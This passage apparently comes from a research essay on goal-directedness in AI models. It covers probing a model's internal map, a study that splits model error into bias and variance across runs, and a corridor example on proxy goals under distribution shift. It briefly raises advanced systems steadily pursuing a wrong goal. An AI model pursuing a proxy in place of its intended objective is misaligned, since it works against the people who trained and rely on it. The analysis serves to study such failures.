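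They also tested whether apparently senseless moves were consistent with the model's internal representation of the map. They trained a small network to reconstruct the map from the model's activations, then computed the best moves on the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. In terms of successor features, these would be errors in ψ with w intact. Some of the matches must be luck, since there are only four moves. Changing activations in a single layer also did not reliably change behaviour, so the reconstructed map may not be what determines the model's moves.

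Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured incoherence by running the same model on the same task many times. They split the error into bias² (how far the average answer is from the correct one) and variance (how much the answers differ from each other), and defined *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all 2025 models, on multiple-choice questions, programming and safety questions. Variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned or acted for longer. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and, less clearly, more incoherent on the hardest.

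In a toy experiment that bears more directly on goals, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers of different sizes to imitate an optimiser that descends a quadratic function step by step. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. From results like these, the researchers predict that the failures of advanced systems will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

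Error-incoherence does not quite match the distinction between agents and devices. In the corridor, the dish-walker ends at the dish every time and scores 0. The agent that steps between cells 0 and 1 forever also scores 0, although it pursues nothing. An agent that chooses at random between two equally near dishes scores 0.25, although it seeks a dish on every run. Low variance shows that a failure is repeatable, but a goal is only one possible reason for that.

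The tasks also had clear correct answers and, in the view of Hägele and colleagues, no meaningful fault in the training objective. None of them separated a proxy from the intended goal as the shifted corridor does, so the results provide little evidence about how models fail under such a shift. Hägele and colleagues expect that, where the training objective is wrong, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models become more capable.
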